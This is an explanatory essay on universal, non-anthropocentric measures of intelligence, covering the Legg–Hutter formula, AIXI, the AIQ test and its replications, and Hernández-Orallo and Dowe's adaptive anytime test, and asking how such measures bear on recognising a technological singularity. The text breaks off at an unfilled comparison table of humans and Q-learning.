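# Whether an objective measure of intelligence can guide AI development, and whether a technological singularity depends on one

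## The claim, where it comes from and what it means

A universal intelligence measure would score any agent, whether human, animal or machine, without using humans as the standard. No such measure is in everyday use. IQ tests are for people, psychologists who study animals usually devise separate tests for different species, and engineers mostly score a program on the one task it performs. Researchers who want a universal measure argue that without one, nobody can say precisely how far artificial intelligence has advanced. Some also link it to the technological singularity, the point at which machines match human intelligence or, in other usages, far exceed it.

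Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, made that link explicit. They designed a test that any system could take and that an examiner could stop at any time. They suggest that adopting such tests could speed up progress in AI, because contests would give builders a great deal of feedback. Websites could also tell bots from humans more reliably, and a service could certify an unknown software agent before letting it in. In the long term, they write, the tests "will be necessary to determine when we reach" the singularity, which they define as the point at which a species is "able to build a system as intelligent as itself". They add that some optimistic researchers expected it in about twenty years, or around 2030.

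By "determine" in that sentence, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mean that people will need a test to know that the point has come. They do not say that people need a test to reach it, though readers often confuse the two claims. Their opening page suggests that a test is not needed to reach it, since they write that achieving general artificial intelligence would not by itself mean that anyone could evaluate intelligence. From an engineer's point of view, they think the most desirable order is a definition first, then a workable measurement, then the machines, but they do not call this order necessary.

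So at least four statements are in play, and the 2010 paper supports them unequally.

- **A measure can gauge progress.** Hernández-Orallo and Dowe clearly believe this. They complain that the field does not know in precise terms how much it has advanced since it began, and that even two consecutive editions of the same contest give results that nobody can compare.
- **A measure can steer research.** They believe this too, and contests are their mechanism, but they offer it as a hope about what acceptance of the tests "could" bring.
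- **Nobody can build an equal without a measure.** They never claim it.
- **Nobody can recognise an equal without a measure.** This is what the sentence about the singularity amounts to.

Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for another. A score might record progress accurately but become a poor target once people start training for it. A team might build a system as intelligent as itself through luck or sheer computing power and not find out for years. The system's achievements could also be so obvious that nobody would bother to test it.

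### What people mean by "singularity"

Under Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's definition, a singularity requires only that a built system be as intelligent as its builders. Most of the writers they cite for the history of the idea meant something more dramatic. The word "singularity" goes back to a conversation between the mathematicians John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam, which Ulam reported in 1958. Von Neumann seems to have meant accelerating technology in general.

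In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. It differs from parity because it starts with a machine already well above its makers and has no natural stopping place.

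Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put numbers on a runaway of this sort. Let c be the size of the computer science community, machines included, with the human community at the start counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then

dc/dt = R·x

so the community grows with the money spent and with what the money buys. Computing also gets cheaper faster when more researchers work on it:

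d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, which makes computing power per dollar double every four years as long as c stays at 1. Putting the equations together gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the c² term, c reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive spending, and this is the "infinity point". In his main scenario, the hardware to match the whole community costs $100 million, spending is $10 million a year, and the infinity point comes after about 11 years. He noted that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, so he did not take this one literally and settled for hundredfold growth over the period.

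The arrival of Solomonoff's human-level machine, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call the singularity, comes roughly two decades before the infinity point. He allowed around ten years to go from that machine to ten thousand copies, and the 11-year period before the infinity point starts only then. His variables are researchers, dollars and computing power, and none is an intelligence score. He does assume that a machine can stand in for a researcher, and a sceptic might ask how anyone would establish that.

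In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) treated greater-than-human intelligence as essential to the singularity, after which existing models of the future stop working. He set the threshold above human parity, though he expected little time to pass between the two. He thought AI might produce this intelligence, but so might computer networks, brain–computer interfaces or improved human biology. He also thought the triggering event would probably come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it. If he was right, people can reach the singularity without a test of intelligence, though how soon they would notice is an open question.

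Later writers mostly kept parity and singularity apart. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use "singularity" for a chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far beyond humanity as a whole, so parity is where the chain begins. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, is stricter and requires an infinite change of some observable quantity in finite time. He also distinguishes an explosion of intelligence from an explosion of speed. He argues that we must clarify what intelligence is before we can say whether anyone inside a simulated society would feel an explosion if everything in it ran uniformly faster. This is a reason, unrelated to parity, to want a definition of intelligence.

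### Agents, environments and short programs

The proposals for a universal measure share a few terms, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. The agent is whatever takes the test, and the environment is the task, or small world, that the agent deals with. In each round, the environment gives the agent a reward and something to observe, and the agent then picks an action. Rewards replace the instructions used in a human exam, since an examiner cannot explain the task to an ape or an infant.

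Hernández-Orallo and Dowe illustrate this with a chimpanzee. It faces three buttons and three cells, and one of the cells contains a ball. If the chimpanzee presses the button that matches the ball's cell, it gets a banana (a reward of 1), and otherwise it gets nothing (a reward of 0). The ball's position is random in every round. A chimpanzee that has worked out the rule earns a banana every round, while one that always presses the same button earns a banana in one round out of three on average. A person or a program could take the same test, with only the banana replaced by another reward.

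An agent's performance in one environment is then its expected total reward there, and it seems natural to call an agent intelligent if it performs well in many environments. Turning this into a measure means choosing which environments to include and how much weight to give each. They cannot all get equal weight, because there are infinitely many. The usual proposal is to give simpler environments more weight, which requires an exact definition of "simple".

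Kolmogorov complexity supplies one. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes a chosen computer U produce x:

K_U(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A program can produce the string 1010101010101010 by writing "10" eight times. If the pattern continued for a million digits, the program would hardly grow, because only the number of repetitions would change. The shortest program for the results of a million coin tosses would almost certainly have to contain more or less the whole sequence. No procedure can find the length of the shortest program for every string, so practical tests have to use approximations.

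The computer U in the formula is the reference machine. It has to be universal, which means that it can imitate any other computer if given a suitable translation program. The complexity of a string therefore differs between any two reference machines by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the string is. If that limit is 1,000 bits, the difference is trivial for a string whose complexity is a million bits, but for a string of sixteen digits it could be larger than the complexity itself. The environments in a practical test are often small, so the choice of machine can matter a good deal, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one to use. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter built their 2007 definition of intelligence from these ideas. They defined it as an agent's expected reward summed over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones.

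### Why IQ will not do, and what kind of number would

An IQ score shows how a person ranks within a population, not how much intelligence they have. IQ was originally a quotient, a child's estimated mental age divided by the child's actual age. Today, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe explain, it is a score normalised against a population, with the average typically set at 100. On the common convention, an IQ of 130 means that a person did better than about 98 per cent of the comparison group. If everybody could suddenly solve twice as many test items, the average would return to 100 once the testers recalculated their norms, and every individual's IQ would be the same as before.

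This is often good enough for humans, but it fails for machines because nobody knows which machines to average over. A company could raise its program's "machine IQ" by adding a thousand bad programs to the population. The same two researchers made the general point to a wider public in *Mammals, machines and mind games. Who's the smartest?* (The Conversation, 2011), writing that intelligence scores are relative to the human population, not absolute. They also conceded that a universal and practical test was still far off.

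Moving beyond rank is not enough, because scales differ in how much information their numbers carry. Temperature is an example. Someone who dips a hand into several bowls of water can order them from coldest to warmest but can say nothing more. That ordering is an **ordinal** scale. A Celsius thermometer gives an **interval** scale, on which differences are comparable, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. But water at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as water at 10, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. Measured in kelvins, which start at absolute zero, it is about 3.5 per cent hotter. The kelvin scale is a **ratio** scale, and so is length, where two metres is twice one metre.

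Statements about AI differ in the kind of scale they need. An ordinal scale is enough to recognise parity, provided that it covers both humans and machines, because the question is only whether the machine ranks below its builders. Saying that AI advanced more this year than last requires an interval scale, on which differences can be compared. "Ten times as intelligent as a human" makes sense only on a ratio scale. With only an ordinal scale, the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and the scores 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 describe the same four systems equally well, so whether intelligence appears to be exploding depends on which set of scores one chooses.

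It may not even be possible to rank machines and humans in a single order of intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect machines to reach human level on some factors of intelligence sooner than on others, so they call for a battery of tests as the singularity approaches. If a machine is ahead of humans on half the tests and behind on the other half, whether it is as intelligent as a human depends on how someone chooses to combine the results.

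### Who holds what

Legg and Hutter hold that intelligence has a single formal definition that covers every possible agent. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept the basic idea but insist that a definition is not yet a test. *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the page of their research project anYnt (2009 to 2011), gives the ultimate goal as a practical way to measure higher animals, humans and machines alike. Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it can pass for a human in conversation, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe think this tests humanity, not intelligence. Many researchers measure only their own task, as Zatuchna and Bagnall did in 2009 when they compared learning programs on mazes using a measure of complexity made for mazes. According to Hutter, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that one can reason about an intelligence explosion without defining intelligence, because it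 is enough that abilities correlated with it might explode. Herrmann, Call and colleagues dispute that humans simply have more general intelligence. When they gave children and apes the same tasks in 2007, the children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on tasks about the physical world, and the children did better only on social tasks.

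## The case for a measure over all computable environments

### What the informal definitions share

Psychologists have defined intelligence in dozens of ways. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) argue that most of these definitions share a core that can be expressed mathematically. They start from ten definitions. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, spoke of adapting oneself to circumstances. David Wechsler, whose tests are still widely used, spoke of acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment. Robert Sternberg defined intelligence as skill at getting what one wants out of life.

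Each definition describes someone who faces a situation outside themselves and does well or badly in it. Doing well implies a goal, though the definitions don't specify which. Most also stress learning and adapting, so the situation must include something unexpected. Legg and Hutter combine these ideas in one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

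Legg and Hutter picked the ten definitions because they saw a similar outlook in them, so the agreement partly reflects their selection. Definitions that look different are a harder test, such as a statement signed by 52 experts that lists reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and quick learning. Legg and Hutter reply that anyone who lacked one of these abilities would reach fewer goals, so their definition already covers them. They regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities, whatever those are, so a machine might achieve it through abilities that no human has.

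Psychologists also disagree about whether a young child, who learns faster than an adult but can do less, is as intelligent. Legg and Hutter trace this dispute to the time allowed for solving a problem. Solving it at once may only show experience, and solving it with unlimited time may take no more than trying every possibility. They want a definition that rewards learning as quickly as the problem permits.

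### Building the formula

In the formula, π stands for the agent and μ for the environment. Legg and Hutter illustrate the two with a coin game. In each round the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. The agent wins both coins if it guesses correctly and nothing otherwise. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is to guess "one" every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that watches how they land will notice and change its guess.

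The value V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning only 0.2 a round, and then earns 1.0 in every round. The quick agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the explorer leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. If both went on forever, both totals would be infinite and comparing them would be meaningless.

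Engineers usually solve this by discounting, which means shrinking each reward by a fixed factor for every round of delay. With a factor of 0.95, an agent has no reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter object that any such horizon is too short for some task, since a horizon that is long enough for tic-tac-toe is too short for chess. They also wanted one definition of intelligence, and a discount factor would give them a different definition for every setting. So they put the limit on the environments instead. They admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1:

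V(π, μ) = expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

Because the measure caps the total reward in each environment, the environment determines how much early rewards count against late ones. Critics objected that the real universe has no such cap. Legg and Hutter answer that the universe doesn't itself give rewards. Something has to interpret its state as good or bad for the agent, and that interpreter can keep the total under the cap.

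They define the "wide range" as every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Such an environment can still involve chance, as the coin game does. They exclude environments that no program could describe, because nobody could run a test in one and most have no structure to learn. They think this excludes little of importance, since no known law of physics is uncomputable. The range is broad in order to separate flexible agents from narrow ones. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

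Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that among explanations that fit the evidence, one should prefer the simplest. IQ tests already rely on this principle. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. An examiner who marks 10 as correct is rewarding a preference for simple patterns.

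Sometimes this preference leads to disaster. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Whoever says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible person says yes, but the man has decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A dim player who says no survives by luck. So a fair measure has to average over many environments, so that the sensible policy scores well even though it fails in some.

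The weight is 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. This is the chance of producing the environment's shortest program by tossing a coin for every bit. Because the weights are unequal, the "no free lunch" theorem, which critics cite against the measure, does not apply. Under that theorem, no method beats any other on average over all problems if every problem counts the same.

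A complex environment can be easy. For example, it could give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, even if the agent does nothing. Legg and Hutter still weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty, because Occam's razor applies to the agent's theories of how the environment works, not to the behaviour that earns the reward.

The whole formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the admitted environments. Legg and Hutter call Υ(π) (the Greek letter is upsilon) the universal intelligence of agent π. The weights add up to at most 1 and so does the reward in any environment, which means that every score lies between 0 and 1.

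### Three environments

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 7 bits. Agent A does very badly in the two simpler ones and perfectly in the most complex one, while Agent B does the reverse.

| Complexity | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.2500 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0500 | 0.2250 |
| 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
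| 7 bits | 0.0078 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.0078 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.070 | 0.256 |

Both agents collect 1.4 in total reward, so they would tie under an unweighted average, but B scores far higher once the environments are weighted. A's perfect result in the complex environment adds less than 0.008 to its score. A could have gained as much by raising its reward in the simplest environment from 0.2 to about 0.23.

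The measure generally gives specialists low scores. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so its weight is small, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing in other environments. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below a basic learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, repeats that action nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. This ranking follows from measuring general ability, though many people would find it odd. Complex environments still matter collectively because there are so many of them, but an agent can't get a high score by mastering only a few.

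### AIXI, the top of the scale

Legg and Hutter also compare a few imaginary agents to see whether the formula ranks them sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no pattern. The basic learner does better, and a version that remembers the last two rounds does better still, since it can discover, for example, that alternating between "up" and "down" is rewarded. A version that also looks two rewards ahead can handle a playground slide, where climbing the ladder brings no reward and sliding down brings more than resting at the bottom. The order is clear because each agent can do everything the previous one could and more. For more sophisticated agents, Legg and Hutter admit, it usually can't be shown theoretically which of two scores higher.

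The highest possible score on this measure belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI starts by assuming that it could be in any computable environment, with simpler ones more probable. As observations come in, it discards the environments they rule out and raises the probability of those that predicted them. Before each action, it considers every possible future in every remaining environment and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

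AIXI's position is partly by design, since Legg and Hutter say openly that they derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match the equations for AIXI. A separate theorem gives stronger evidence that AIXI deserves its position: it converges to the best possible performance in any environment where a general agent can. It presumably wouldn't win everywhere. In the game with the banknotes, it would probably have learned to say yes by the thirteenth round, like everybody else. AIXI is also impossible to build, because no computer can calculate K, and even if K were known, searching through possible futures would take far too long.

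An explosion in Hutter's strict sense requires some quantity to grow without bound. Υ cannot be that quantity because machines' scores could only approach AIXI's, however often the machines improved themselves. A singularity with an infinite explosion would need something else to grow without bound, such as speed or the number of machines.

### What the authors call objective, and what they concede

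An agent's Υ does not depend on how other agents perform, so it avoids the main problem with IQ. It also needs no human judge, and no committee to decide whether verbal puzzles matter more than visual ones. Legg and Hutter build the measure on computation, and every model of computation proposed so far has the same power. This suggests to them that computation is a basic fact of mathematics and not the product of one culture or species. They therefore call the measure objective and "in no way anthropocentric".

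The measure also depends only on how well an agent performs, not on what goes on inside it. A huge table of stored answers would count as highly intelligent if it performed well across the environments. Efficiency doesn't count either, since a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

Legg and Hutter do not know how humans would score on the measure, which makes it awkward to use for recognising parity. They point out that much of the human brain specialises in handling signals from human senses, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some existing learning algorithms. If people scored about the same as a simple program, one could conclude either that parity arrived long ago or that the measure misses what people care about, and the formula gives no way to decide between the two.

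Legg and Hutter concede that changing the reference machine, on which program lengths are counted, can change the relative intelligence of two agents. In the example above, a machine that made the 7-bit environment the simplest of the three could put A ahead. They suggest keeping the reference machine simple and expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, though later proofs showed that it can be severe. They also concede that nobody has found an elegant solution. The need to choose a machine is hard to reconcile with their statement that the measure depends on no subjective criteria.

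Legg and Hutter also concede that nobody can compute Υ for any agent, because nobody can compute K. They reply that they are offering a definition, not a test, and compare it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, which no finite set of checks can establish. If they had defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter would likewise rather keep the ideal definition and improve the tests. They sketch a test that would generate many random programs, use each as an environment, and combine the agent's results.

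### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Four years later, Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built that test and named it the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. It avoids computing K, the complexity of each environment, by sampling programs at random. If a program's bits come from coin tosses, a program of n bits turns up with probability 2^(−n), so short programs appear often and long ones rarely. Because the sampling already gives simpler environments more weight, the agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sampled programs. By contrast, Hernández-Orallo's earlier sequence test, the C-test, took more than two trillion program runs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program.

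Legg and Veness used BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as their reference machine, and added an instruction that writes a random symbol. In each round, a program reads the agent's recent actions, runs for at most 1,000 steps, and writes an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. They threw away programs that ran over the limit, which left about 90 per cent. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

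Six agents took the test. Random chose its actions blindly. Freq tracked the average reward of each action and ignored the observations. Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) were versions of Q-learning, a standard method from 1989 that estimates how much each action is worth in each situation. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, needed so much computing time that it was the only agent run on fewer than 10,000 sampled programs per test. In episodes of 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in the order that Legg and Veness had expected, from last to first: Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI.

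In shorter episodes every learning agent scored lower. MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly, while the others kept their order. Whether MC-AIXI comes first therefore depends on how long the tester gives the agents to learn. Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid this problem in their definition by requiring each environment to keep its total reward below 1. Nobody can check whether a random program meets that requirement, so Legg and Veness dropped it and ran episodes of fixed length.

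Legg and Veness also varied the test by changing the number of symbols from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, enlarging the observations, swapping the order of observation and reward, and raising the limit on computing time. They report that the results stayed qualitatively the same. But these were small changes to one reference machine, and they acknowledge that this is a single data point. They also point out that no experiment can prove an intelligence test correct. Their experiment shows that the ranking matched what the researchers already believed about six programs. No person or animal took the test, so the experiment provides no evidence that the scale works across species.

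### Reproducing the test

Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiments with mixed results. The detailed figures come from slides for an earlier talk, Vadinský (2016), *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*. With five symbols and newly sampled programs, Freq and the three Q-learners scored within 1.4 points of their original results at every episode length. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than before in the shortest episodes and 4.3 points lower in the longest. The agents' ranking by best score did not change.

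That order changed when Vadinský varied the number of symbols, which also changed the number of actions available to the agents. With more actions, every agent except Freq scored lower, and MC-AIXI's score fell the most. This contradicts what Legg and Veness reported. Vadinský suspected that the agents' settings were too closely tuned to the five-symbol version. If he was right, the problem is the tuning rather than the measure, but a user of the test would have trouble telling which was at fault.

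MC-AIXI's score depends heavily on its settings. Vadinský tried 840 configurations because Legg and Veness had not published theirs. In the longest episodes, the worst group averaged about 27 points and the best about 52. An AIQ score for MC-AIXI therefore means little without its settings, and a fair comparison requires a computationally demanding search for the best settings of every agent. Vadinský concluded that the test seems reliable but depends on the reference machine, and that it may be too simple to reveal large differences between agents. In *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018), a review of the alternatives from the same year, he still judged the test the most suitable practical candidate.

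Vadinský and Zeman (2024) later applied the test to deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, they compared two such methods, VPG and PPO, with Q-learning. With enough training, all three reached similar top scores, and they differed greatly only when training was short. Vadinský and Zeman take this as a sign that the test is useful. But a measure of progress ought to distinguish Q-learning, which dates from 1989, from its modern successors, and here the methods differed in how fast they learned, not in their final scores. Either the newer methods have no advantage in small abstract worlds, or the worlds are too small to reveal one.

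### Since the arrival of language models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a run of AIQ, or any other direct estimate of Υ, on a current large language model. One reason may be the computation required, since testing a model on ten thousand programs for 100,000 rounds each would take a billion answers, one per round.

Theorists still use the formula as a starting point. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) restates it in terms of decision theory and supports tying intelligence to the quality of decisions across many environments. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on energy efficiency, begins with Υ, calls it practically uncomputable, and replaces it with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks. This sum can be calculated, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights, and Legg and Hutter had wanted a measure that didn't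 depend on that human choice.

The most closely related test that has been applied to current models is a new version of the C-test. The original C-test asks for the next item in a letter series and rates each series by the complexity of its pattern. For example, the series a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9. Legg and Hutter thought well of the test but objected that the test-taker only predicts and never acts. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) keeps the format but uses a language model as the reference machine. An item's difficulty is the number of bits the model needs to encode a description of the pattern in ordinary words, plus the logarithm of the number of steps it takes to carry out the description. One example begins "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". A minimal computer would need a program containing more or less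 the full list, while a language model can work from "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy".

Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models. They did worse on items that were harder by the measure, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Their overall scores had a correlation of 0.76 with an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. He reports ability in bits and claims that this is a ratio scale, which would allow statements like "twice as able". He can also produce valid items that are too hard for even the strongest of the twelve.

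This is better evidence that complexity can predict difficulty for modern AI than any from AIQ. But it is limited, because Hernández-Orallo deliberately chooses a reference machine tied to human culture. A chimpanzee, or an intelligent machine that had never seen human writing, would fail the item about Italy only because it knew no geography.

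## The case for a practical test that any system could take

### From letter series to environments

Hernández-Orallo was giving people a test built on algorithmic complexity years before Legg and Hutter published their definition. In the original C-test, from the late 1990s, people continue letter series that a computer generates and rates for difficulty in advance. An example is a, a, z, c, y, e, x. Every second letter, starting with the first, runs backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x). The letters in between go forward two at a time (a, c, e), so the answer is g. This series has a complexity of 12, compared with 9 for a, d, g, j.

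These numbers come from a variant of Kolmogorov complexity called Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps counts as 20. Calculating Kt is slow, but a computer can do it because once it has found one program that produces the series, it can ignore any that would run much longer. Hernández-Orallo also kept only series with one explanation far simpler than its rivals, so that nobody would lose marks for an equally good alternative. People's results on the C-test correlated highly with their results on a conventional IQ test, and he planned to test machines next.

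In 2003, Dowe and a colleague, P. Sanghi, showed that a relatively simple program could score reasonably well on some typical IQ tests if it was specialised for them. C-test items look much like IQ items, so a specialised program would presumably do reasonably well on the C-test too. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that the C-test covered only part of intelligence at best, rather than that the program was as intelligent as the people it matched.

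Legg and Hutter's environments were a better starting point than letter series because they require the examinee to explore, plan and deal with the results of earlier choices.

### Turning the definition into a test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted their test to work at any ability and any speed. They called it an anytime test because an examiner can stop it early and still get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. The table pairs each obstacle they found in the Legg–Hutter measure with their fix.

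| Obstacle | Repair |
|---|---|
| Nobody can compute an environment's Kolmogorov complexity | A computable complexity that includes response time |
| There are infinitely many environments | A finite sample, limited to environments where the agent's actions matter |
| Each environment goes on for ever | A limited number of rounds, or a limited time |
| Total reward has a cap, so the agent may use most of it up early | Rewards between −1 and 1, averaged over the rounds |
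| The simplest environments dominate the score | Difficulty that rises and falls with the agent's results |
| The agent's speed doesn't count | Time limits that start tiny and grow |

The new complexity measure is the length of the environment's program plus the logarithm of the longest time the environment takes to respond in any round, up to a set number of rounds. It is computable, and it makes slow environments rarer, which matters when the examinee has to wait for a reply after every move.

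Sampling environments for the test is difficult. If the examiner drew them by Legg and Hutter's weights, the simplest would come up half the time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that about sixteen environments would carry 95 per cent of the weight. Results in such simple environments are unstable. It is also unclear why an agent that masters every environment below 20 bits of complexity and none above should score higher than one that does fairly well in all of them.

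Many environments are useless for telling agents apart, such as one that always gives the same reward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore require every environment to be **reward-sensitive**. At any point, the agent must have at least two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within a set number of moves. An agent may make an irreversible mistake, such as walking through the wrong door, but its actions after that must still affect its reward. Draughts fails this condition because some positions are lost whatever the player does. It would meet the condition if losing in 45 moves scored better than losing in 25.

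Environments must also be **balanced**, meaning that an agent acting at random earns an average reward of zero. If all rewards were positive, a fast but stupid agent could score high just by making more moves. Negative rewards need not involve punishment. An ape might get two pieces of fruit for a high reward, one for a middling reward and none for a low one.

Averaging also creates a loophole, because an agent could act at random until it happened to be ahead and then stop, keeping its lucky average. The examiner therefore counts only the agent's earliest moves, and the share that counts equals the share of the elapsed time that had passed when the agent last moved. If an agent makes ten moves in the first half of the session and then rests until the end, only the first five count. The longer an agent rests, the fewer of its moves count.

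### How the anytime test adapts

The examiner starts with an environment of complexity 1 and a time limit of one microsecond. After each environment, the examiner updates both figures:

new complexity = old complexity × (1 + average reward / 2)

new time limit = old time limit × 1.5

An agent that earns the maximum reward of 1 at complexity 10 moves to complexity 15, and one that earns −1 drops to 5. The agent never sees the same environment twice. Its score is its average reward over all the environments so far. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe compare the procedure to a random collection of video games, where a player tries the easy ones briefly and spends more time on the harder ones.

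The size of each step depends on the reward to prevent cheating. If the agent moved up one level after any success and down one after any failure, it could score 1 on an easy environment, narrowly fail the next, return to the easy level and repeat this forever, averaging about 0.5. Under the actual rule, an agent that has risen from level 10 to level 15 needs a reward of about −0.67 to get back to level 10, so its average over the two environments is about 0.17.

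Speed causes more trouble. With the published settings, each of the first 35 environments lasts less than a second, and together they take about three seconds. A person who needs a second to make a move scores zero in all of them. A 20-minute test would end during the 50th environment, so a human who played the remaining fifteen perfectly would average only about 0.3. A program that reacts within microseconds could score close to 1. The human's zeros would make up more than half of the scores until the test had run for about seven weeks.

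Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that slow agents collect zeros at first, but point out that the effect fades in longer tests. They also let the examiner choose other starting values when something is known about the examinee. This is hard to reconcile with their own objection that results can't be compared if tests are set up differently for different examinees. Their better answer is a second version that limits the number of moves instead of the time. An agent that does badly on the timed version and well on the untimed one is slow but intelligent. The examiner then has two scores for each agent, and someone must decide how much weight to give speed before ranking two agents.

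### Good and Evil on a grid

One of their worked examples is a board of nine by nine cells whose edges wrap round, so that an agent leaving on the left reappears on the right. The agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. Two objects, called Good and Evil, also move around the board, each repeating a fixed sequence of moves. The agent's reward in each round is

reward = 1 / (distance to Good + 1) − 1 / (distance to Evil + 1)

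If the agent is on Good's cell and Evil is four cells away, the reward is 1/1 − 1/5 = 0.8. If the agent is one cell from Good and three from Evil, the reward is 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25. The reward is zero when the agent is equally far from both, and −0.8 when it is on Evil's cell and Good is four cells away. An agent that wanders at random is as likely to be near Good as near Evil, so its reward averages zero.

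Suppose Good always moves left and Evil always moves right. An agent can do well with the crude strategy of wandering until the reward exceeds 0.5 and then continually moving left. A reward above 0.5 is possible only on Good's cell, so from then on the agent travels with Good. If Good and Evil are about to collide, one of them, chosen at random, stays put, so the agent may lose Good and have to search again. Longer sequences of moves make the environment more complex, and an agent needs more memory to exploit them.

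Hernández-Orallo later generalised the board to networks of cells of any shape, which can contain other objects and agents. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011) tested a simplified version on four programs in *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*. One moved at random. A "follower" stepped onto Good's cell whenever Good was in a neighbouring cell. An "oracle" cheated by seeing where Good would go next. The fourth was Q-learning, which stores in a table its estimates of each action's value.

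In one network of eight cells, after 10,000 moves, the random program averaged 0, the follower nearly 0.5, Q-learning about 0.625 and the oracle about 0.83. Across a few hundred environments, Q-learning did worse as complexity rose, while the other three were barely affected. The theory predicts this decline for a program that has to learn the pattern. But Q-learning needed thousands of moves to overtake the follower, which is too many to ask of a human volunteer.

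### Twenty people and Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) recruited twenty PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged between 20 and 50. Each did seven exercises. The first used a network of three cells and lasted 20 moves, and each later exercise added one cell and ten moves, up to nine cells and 80 moves. At about four seconds a move, the 350 moves took a little over 20 minutes. Q-learning did the same twenty sets of exercises separately. The trial left out the anytime test's time limits and adaptive difficulty, so it tested a prototype and not the full design.

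People saw the cells as coloured squares on a screen. Good and Evil appeared as neutral symbols, because a skull would have revealed which one was Evil. An arrow in a green or red circle showed a good or bad reward. The instructions told people which symbol was theirs, that speed didn't matter, and that they should collect as many positive rewards as they could. People had to discover that the other two symbols controlled the rewards. Q-learning received the position of every object as a short string of digits. The researchers had tuned its two settings beforehand by trying 400 combinations in random environments.

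| | Q-learning | Humans |
|---|---|---|
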